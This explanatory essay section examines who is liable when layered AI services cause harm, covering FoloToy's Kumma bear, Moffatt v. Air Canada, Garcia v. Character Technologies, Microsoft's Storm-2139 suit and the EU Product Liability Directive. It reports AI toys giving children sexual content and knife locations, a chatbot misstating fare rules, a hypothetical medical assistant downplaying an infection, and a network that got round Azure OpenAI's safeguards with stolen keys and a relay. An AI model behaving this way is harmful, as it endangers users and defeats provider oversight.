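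A label is also easy to produce and read, but a name alone does not show the version, the settings, or whether the gateway sometimes uses a backup model. Some users may take the filing number as a sign of quality, although the filing mainly concerns security and content. Because the label depends on the filing, a company can be fully open about its supplier and still not be allowed to operate. A Chinese operator whose app truthfully displayed "Claude" would be admitting to using an unapproved model, so operators who rely on foreign models have a strong reason to hide them.

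This last problem comes from the approval system, not the label. The EU could legally require confidential disclosure to business customers and require a public label, without a filing number, only for consumer apps. If no single name would be accurate, a details page can list several models. The app company has to know which models it uses anyway, because it must follow their developers' usage policies.

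## Who answers when a layered service causes harm

Disclosure rules can help people learn which model a service runs on, but they do not compensate anyone the service has harmed. Deloitte's client could point to professional standards in its contract, and the SEC could use securities law against Presto. A child with a talking toy or a passenger reading an airline's website has neither such a contract nor shares in the company. Their protection depends on whether the companies in the chain enforce their own rules, and on which of those companies a court will hold liable.

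### FoloToy's bear and OpenAI's suspension

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four toys with built-in chatbots in 2025. In November, *Trouble in Toyland 2025* (Murray, Cross and colleagues, 2025) reported that some of the toys discussed explicit sexual topics at length or told testers where a child could find matches and knives. The worst was Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the Singapore company FoloToy. According to Futurism, the bear was using OpenAI's GPT-4o by default when it gave some of its worst replies.

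Futurism's *Not Playing Around* reported that OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days for violating its policies, and that FoloToy stopped selling all its products. FoloToy soon put the bear back on sale after what it called "a full week of rigorous review", according to Gizmodo's *AI Teddy Bear That Talked Fetishes and Knives Is Back*.

It was then unclear which model the bear used. Futurism found GPT-5.1, OpenAI's newest model at the time, among the options in the web portal where owners choose Kumma's AI. AFP found that FoloToy's website named Coze, a platform for building chatbots owned by the Chinese company ByteDance. Both names came from FoloToy, and neither is good evidence of which model answered a child, because a menu can list a model that no longer works and Coze's name doesn't identify the model behind its chatbots.

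For months, FoloToy's advertising conflicted with OpenAI's account of the company's access. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1 in March 2026, while OpenAI told PIRG that the company's access was still revoked. Landymore suggests that FoloToy may have been lying, opened a new account under another name, or used one of OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download. If it used an open-weight model, the label would still be false, because GPT-5.1 is not open-weight. FoloToy could also have bought GPT-5.1 through a relay or a cloud host, in which case OpenAI's statement about FoloToy's own account would have been true.

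OpenAI also did not know whether its model was inside Alilo's talking bunny, which gave PIRG's testers sexually explicit answers in December 2025. *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* reported that OpenAI was investigating whether Alilo sent any requests to its API.

### What a developer can see and check

When a toy maker buys directly from OpenAI, OpenAI receives the text of every conversation. A talking bear's system prompt would normally mention a bear or a child, so OpenAI could search for such products. The company says it runs classifiers to help ensure that its services do not harm minors. Even so, PIRG's testers exposed Kumma's replies before OpenAI took any public action. A classifier that looks for sexual content may also miss the problem because much of what Kumma wrote would be lawful between adults, so the classifier has to consider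 the listener's age as well as the reply.

The developer can most easily learn about a toy when the toy maker opens an account. PIRG tested this in March 2026 by applying for access at five companies as "PIRG AI Toy Inc.", a name reported in Gadget Review's *20+ "Kids" Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT*. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked "no substantive vetting questions", in PIRG's words, and required little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the applicant planned to build and whether the product was for minors. The testers then built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in less than 15 minutes each.

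The companies' written rules differ too. Google forbids developers to use its AI in products for minors, yet PIRG found at least five toys whose sellers claimed to use Gemini. OpenAI bars children under 13 from using ChatGPT but lets toy makers use its models, and makes them responsible for keeping age-inappropriate content away from children. OpenAI can defend this distinction only if toy makers take precautions that a child using ChatGPT cannot, such as adding filters, restricting topics and testing the result. It did not ask applicants whether they had done so.

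R.J. Cross, who co-wrote the PIRG study, told Landymore that an AI company should at least have a list of customers who say they are making products for children. Asking customers about this at sign-up would take little effort. The developer could then test the products of toy makers who answered honestly, and would have clear grounds to close the accounts of any who lied. The question would not reach a toy maker that buys through a gateway unless the gateway asked it too.

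PIRG repeated its toy tests with seven products in 2026, and Kumma did much better. According to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026), the bear now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Alilo's bunny, marketed for children as young as three, failed for a second year. A $120 panda from GoLabs gave a ten-point list of places to find knives. Kumma's improvement shows that a toy maker can fix much of the problem, but it doesn't show whether a new model or better filters made the difference.

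Shops now impose the heavier penalty. Belsky (2026) reported in *AI toys marketed to kids can veer into explicit conversations* that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's removed the toys PIRG had flagged. A shop can identify a toy without knowing anything about its model, and the toy's maker cannot get around the removal by opening another API account, though it may find another marketplace. More than 155 child safety groups and experts have asked Amazon and eBay to suspend sales of all such toys for under-16s until independent tests show they are safe. They counted more than 50 AI toys on Amazon's US site, many promoted for children from the age of three even though the toys' settings gave an age of 16 to 18.

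FoloToy therefore lost some sales and had to improve its bear. OpenAI lost one customer, perhaps only nominally. There is no public record of a court deciding whether either company owed anything to a family that had bought the toy.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A small Canadian case decided who owed what to a customer. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt looked on Air Canada's website for a reduced bereavement fare. The site's chatbot answered that passengers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days. Its reply linked to the website's bereavement travel page, which ruled out claims after the journey. Moffatt booked two flights at full price, applied for the reduction within days and got no refund.

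In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), Air Canada argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" because it treated the chatbot as a separate legal entity. He held Air Canada responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

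The claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements.

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care, which Rivers found in the relationship between a service provider and a consumer.
2. Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
3. It made the statement negligently. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Rivers saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of a website against another.
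5. The reliance caused a loss. Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

None of these elements concerns the technology. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used, so Rivers described chatbots in general terms. In November 2022, most airline chatbots still gave prewritten answers, so Moffatt may never have dealt with a language model, but the legal result would have been the same. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, calls the decision an incremental step from earlier law on companies' pre-programmed tools.

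Moffatt used a screenshot as evidence and won C$812.02 (C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees). Investigating who built the chatbot would have cost far more. Customers with small losses benefit more from the rule that the public-facing company is responsible for its website than from any right to learn the supplier's name.

The decision does not bind other courts because it came from a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia. Air Canada tried to rely on the terms of its tariff but did not file them, so Rivers did not decide whether a well-drafted disclaimer would have protected the airline. If another company had supplied a faulty chatbot, Air Canada would have had to recover its loss from that company under their contract, and the supplier's identity would have mattered only at that stage.

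### Garcia v. Character Technologies

The same rule helps little when the company facing the public has little money, or when the danger comes from the underlying model. A Florida case tested whether a claim can reach companies further up the chain. Sewell Setzer III, aged 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with characters on the app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, its two founders and Google.

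Google did not sell the app, but according to Garcia's complaint, the founders of Character Technologies had developed the language model LaMDA as Google engineers, and Google refused to release it to the public in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left to form the company, which ran its model on Google's cloud from May 2023. In August 2024, Google paid $2.7 billion in a deal that gave it a licence to the company's model and brought the founders back.

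On May 21, 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of the claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025) continue. At this stage a court assumes the facts the plaintiff alleges are true and decides only whether they would support the claim, so the judge did not find that Google had done anything wrong.

Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable for harm from a finished product if the component was defective and caused the harm. It can also be liable if it substantially participated in integrating the component into the product's design, the integration made the product defective, and that defect caused the harm. A company that only makes and sells a sound part is not liable for its customer's bad design.

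Google argued that Garcia's complaint identified no Google component in Character.AI. The judge agreed that Google would not be a supplier if Character Technologies had only used technology similar to LaMDA, which Google had made public. Similarly, she wrote, a brand-name drug company does not become a generic drug maker's supplier when the generic maker copies its label. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app, and that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. The judge held that these allegations, if true, would support the claim that Google took a substantial part in the integration.

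Garcia's other theory was that Google aided and abetted Character Technologies. This requires substantial help in committing the wrong and actual knowledge of it, not just evidence that the company should have known. Garcia relied on internal Google research into the dangers of its language models to show knowledge. Google argued that it had not given substantial help because it was acting as an ordinary investor and service provider. The US Supreme Court had held in 2023 that Twitter did not aid the terrorist group ISIS by giving it the same service as everyone else. The Florida judge found Google's position different because Garcia alleged that Google offered its services only to sophisticated customers and adapted them to Character Technologies' needs.

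The judge also rejected the argument that software cannot be a product for strict liability, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* explains. She limited this ruling to defects in the app itself, excluding the ideas expressed in it. She was not prepared, at that stage, to hold that the model's output was speech protected by the First Amendment. If a higher court decided that it was, a model developer could use the same First Amendment defence as the app company.

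Google told Law360 that it had no part in making or running the app or any of its components (*Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*). In January 2026, before a jury had tested that statement, the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and they did not publish the terms. The case therefore left open whether the app contained Google technology, whether renting out processors can make a cloud company a component supplier, whether the model was defective, and whether a defect caused Sewell's death.

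### Why Garcia may not reach an ordinary API supplier

A developer that sells access to its model through an API is more clearly a component supplier than Google was, because the model's output goes straight into the product. If a child had burned herself after following Kumma's instructions for lighting a match, her parents could have argued that GPT-4o was the defective component. OpenAI would probably have answered that being able to explain how to light a match does not make a model for adults defective, and that FoloToy chose to put the model in a teddy bear.

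The parents could instead try to show that OpenAI took a substantial part in integrating the model. This would be difficult with a customer that signed up with an email address and a card. The Florida judge cited an earlier case in which even designing car seats together with the carmaker did not count as substantial participation. Aiding and abetting would be harder still to prove, since OpenAI would have to have known about the defective toy and it sold FoloToy the same service as other developers.

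These rules give developers a reason not to look closely at what their customers build. A developer that asks every applicant whether children will use its product, tests the resulting toys and helps to correct them gains knowledge of the toys and becomes involved in their design, while one that asks nothing can argue that it was a distant supplier of a general service. OpenAI's partnership with the toy maker Mattel, announced in 2025, could therefore expose it to more legal risk than its dealings with FoloToy, even if the Mattel toys are much safer.

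Garcia alone would give a developer's lawyers reason to prefer a short sign-up form, but developers also have reasons to learn how customers use their models. A developer that tests toys will prevent some injuries and avoid lawsuits over them. Courts could also make ignorance less of an advantage by treating a failure to ask obvious questions as negligence, which does not require actual knowledge. An application from "PIRG AI Toy Inc." would be a good test of what counts as obvious.

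### Microsoft and Storm-2139

In the cases so far, the injured person looked for a company to hold responsible. Microsoft instead sued the intermediaries who were abusing its service, filing a case in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024 against ten unidentified people. It later described them as part of a network it calls Storm-2139.

*Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), a post by Microsoft's Digital Crimes Unit, describes a network whose members collected customer credentials that had leaked onto the public internet and used them to enter accounts with AI services. They altered what the services could do and resold the access, along with instructions for producing forbidden material, including fake intimate images of celebrities. Microsoft divides the network into creators, who wrote the tools; providers, who adapted and sold them, often in several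 price tiers; and users, who made the images.

According to the court papers, a buyer typed a prompt into a program called de3u, which looked like an ordinary interface to OpenAI's image generator. The program sent the prompt to a relay, which forwarded it to Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service with an API key stolen from a paying customer. The request appeared to Microsoft to come from that customer, so the key led to the victim of the theft rather than the thief.

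Microsoft found the thieves after the court let it seize a website central to the operation. The seizure cut off part of the service and gave investigators evidence about the people behind it. Members of the network then speculated in their chat channels about who had been exposed, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers to blame others. In February 2025, Microsoft named four defendants, from Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States, whose names it withheld to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

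The theft made the legal case much simpler than one against an ordinary relay. Microsoft could use laws against unauthorised computer access, which do not require a contract with the defendants. Against a relay that runs on honestly bought subscriptions, a developer would have to rely on its terms of use and first find the person who accepted them. The operation also depended on the seized website, whereas the wider relay market has no single point of failure.

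The suit did little for the people who had suffered most. The women in the faked images were not parties, and an order against the network would not compensate them. Customers whose keys had leaked might have to persuade their provider to cancel a thief's charges. A Virginia judgment is also hard to enforce in Iran. Microsoft could realistically obtain only the seized website, public exposure of the defendants and material for prosecutors.

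### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The European Union has rules on the question the Garcia settlement left open. Its Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026. Each member state has to turn it into national law, so details will vary. The directive lets an injured person claim compensation after the harm, whereas the AI Act sets requirements for companies in advance.

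The directive replaces rules from 1985 that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new text expressly covers software, whether it runs on the user's device or on a remote server, and its preamble includes AI systems. Liability is strict, so the injured person has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take into account foreseeable use, any ability of the product to go on learning, and the needs of the group it is meant for, so a toy bear for three-year-olds has to be safer than a chatbot for adults.

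Several companies can be liable for one product. The manufacturer is liable, and a company that puts its own name on a product and presents itself as its maker counts as a manufacturer. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer integrated the component, or agreed to its integration, and the component made the whole product defective. A component can be intangible, including a digital service without which the product would lose one of its functions. A rented language model fits that description well. When two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can claim the full amount from any of them.

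The directive also covers manufacturers outside the EU and makes the importer liable alongside them. If the injured person cannot find a responsible company in the EU, she can ask the shop that sold the product to name one, or to name its own supplier. A shop that does not answer within a month becomes liable itself. If an EU company had imported or resold a toy like Kumma, which is sold from Singapore, a parent in Madrid would have a company in the EU to sue.

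Two further rules deal with secrecy. If an injured person presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, with protection for trade secrets. And the court must presume that the product was defective in any of these situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage.
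- An obvious malfunction during foreseeable use caused the damage.

The court can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the injured person shows that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

### A claim from the clinic's patient

Suppose the patient with the swollen knee lives in Lyon. In March 2027, she tells the clinic's assistant that the knee is hot and that she has a fever. The assistant replies that swelling usually passes and books her an appointment for nine days later. The knee is infected, and she suffers permanent damage that a court values at €80,000. An app company in Lisbon launched the assistant in January 2027. The company buys the model through a reseller in Tallinn, which advertises the flagship model of a developer in San Francisco.

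The patient does not know about Tallinn or San Francisco, but she can still sue the app company as the manufacturer. She may also be able to sue the clinic because it put its own name on the assistant, though the clinic would argue that nobody would assume it made the software.

The patient's conversation and medical records make her claim plausible, so the court orders the app company to produce the system prompt, the logs and its contract with the reseller. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the assistant was defective. If the company kept no logs, it cannot disclose them, but the patient can argue that she faces excessive difficulty proving her case through no fault of her own.

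The patient needs a medical expert to show that the delay caused her damage. Suppose 10 of 100 such infections cause lasting damage when treated the same day, and 50 of 100 do when treated after nine days. Of the 50 patients with lasting damage after the delay, 40 would have avoided it with prompt treatment. The chance that the delay caused this patient's damage is then 40 out of 50, or 80%, which strongly supports a causal link. She must also show that she would have sought care at once if the assistant had told her to.

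The app company's best defence may be that the assistant only gave her information. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a copy of the Austrian newspaper Krone was not a defective product, even though it contained a dangerous health tip telling readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes. The new directive's preamble also states that information is not a product. The patient would answer that the newspaper only printed a columnist's mistake, while the assistant produced the reply itself and then acted on it by choosing a late appointment. Her argument is stronger, because otherwise the directive's coverage of AI systems would mean little for any product that communicates in words. No court has ruled on the point under the new directive.

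The disclosed evidence then determines whether anyone else has to pay.

| What the evidence shows | Who owes the patient | Who probably bears the cost |
|---|---|---|
| The advertised model answered, and the system prompt told it to reassure patients | App company | App company |
| The advertised model answered, and it plays down infections whatever its instructions | App company and developer | Mostly the developer |
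| The reseller sent the request to a cheaper model | App company, and probably the reseller | Reseller, if it can pay |
| No reliable record exists | App company | App company |

In the first case, the developer has a defence, because a component maker is not liable if the defect comes from the design of the product that contains its component or from the product manufacturer's instructions to it. The app company's system prompt would be the main evidence. In the second case, the developer could not rely on its usage policy against the patient, because the directive does not let companies use a contract to exclude liability to an injured person. The developer's terms would only determine how it and its business customers split the compensation.

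Tests and proofs of which model answered become valuable in the third case. The developer would search its records, find no such request and ask the court to dismiss the claim against it. The app company would need its own evidence against the reseller, such as saved replies flagged by a test like KBF, or the absence of a cryptographic proof that the contract required. Whether the reseller counts as a component maker is less certain. It chose the model and provides a digital service that the assistant cannot work without. However, it might object that the app company never agreed to that model, so the integration was outside the manufacturer's control. It would be odd if a reseller could escape liability because it had deceived its customer, but the wording does not rule out the argument.

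If the cheaper model was open-weight, its developer may not be liable, since the directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. But a company such as Moonshot, which gives away model weights and also sells access to the same models, would have trouble showing that its release was not commercial.

If the court assigns 60% of the responsibility to the Tallinn reseller, the app company still pays the patient the full €80,000, then claims €48,000 from the reseller. If the reseller is a small firm, its contract with the app company may have waived that claim, which the directive permits for small makers of software components. If the reseller is an anonymous relay, like most of those in the CISPA audit, the app company will probably bear the whole loss.

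The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data not used for work. Moffatt's overpaid fare falls outside it, so a European passenger with the same complaint would have to rely on national contract or negligence law. If the clinic had already been using the assistant in November 2026, the 1985 rules would still apply, and the patient would first have to persuade the court that software was a product.
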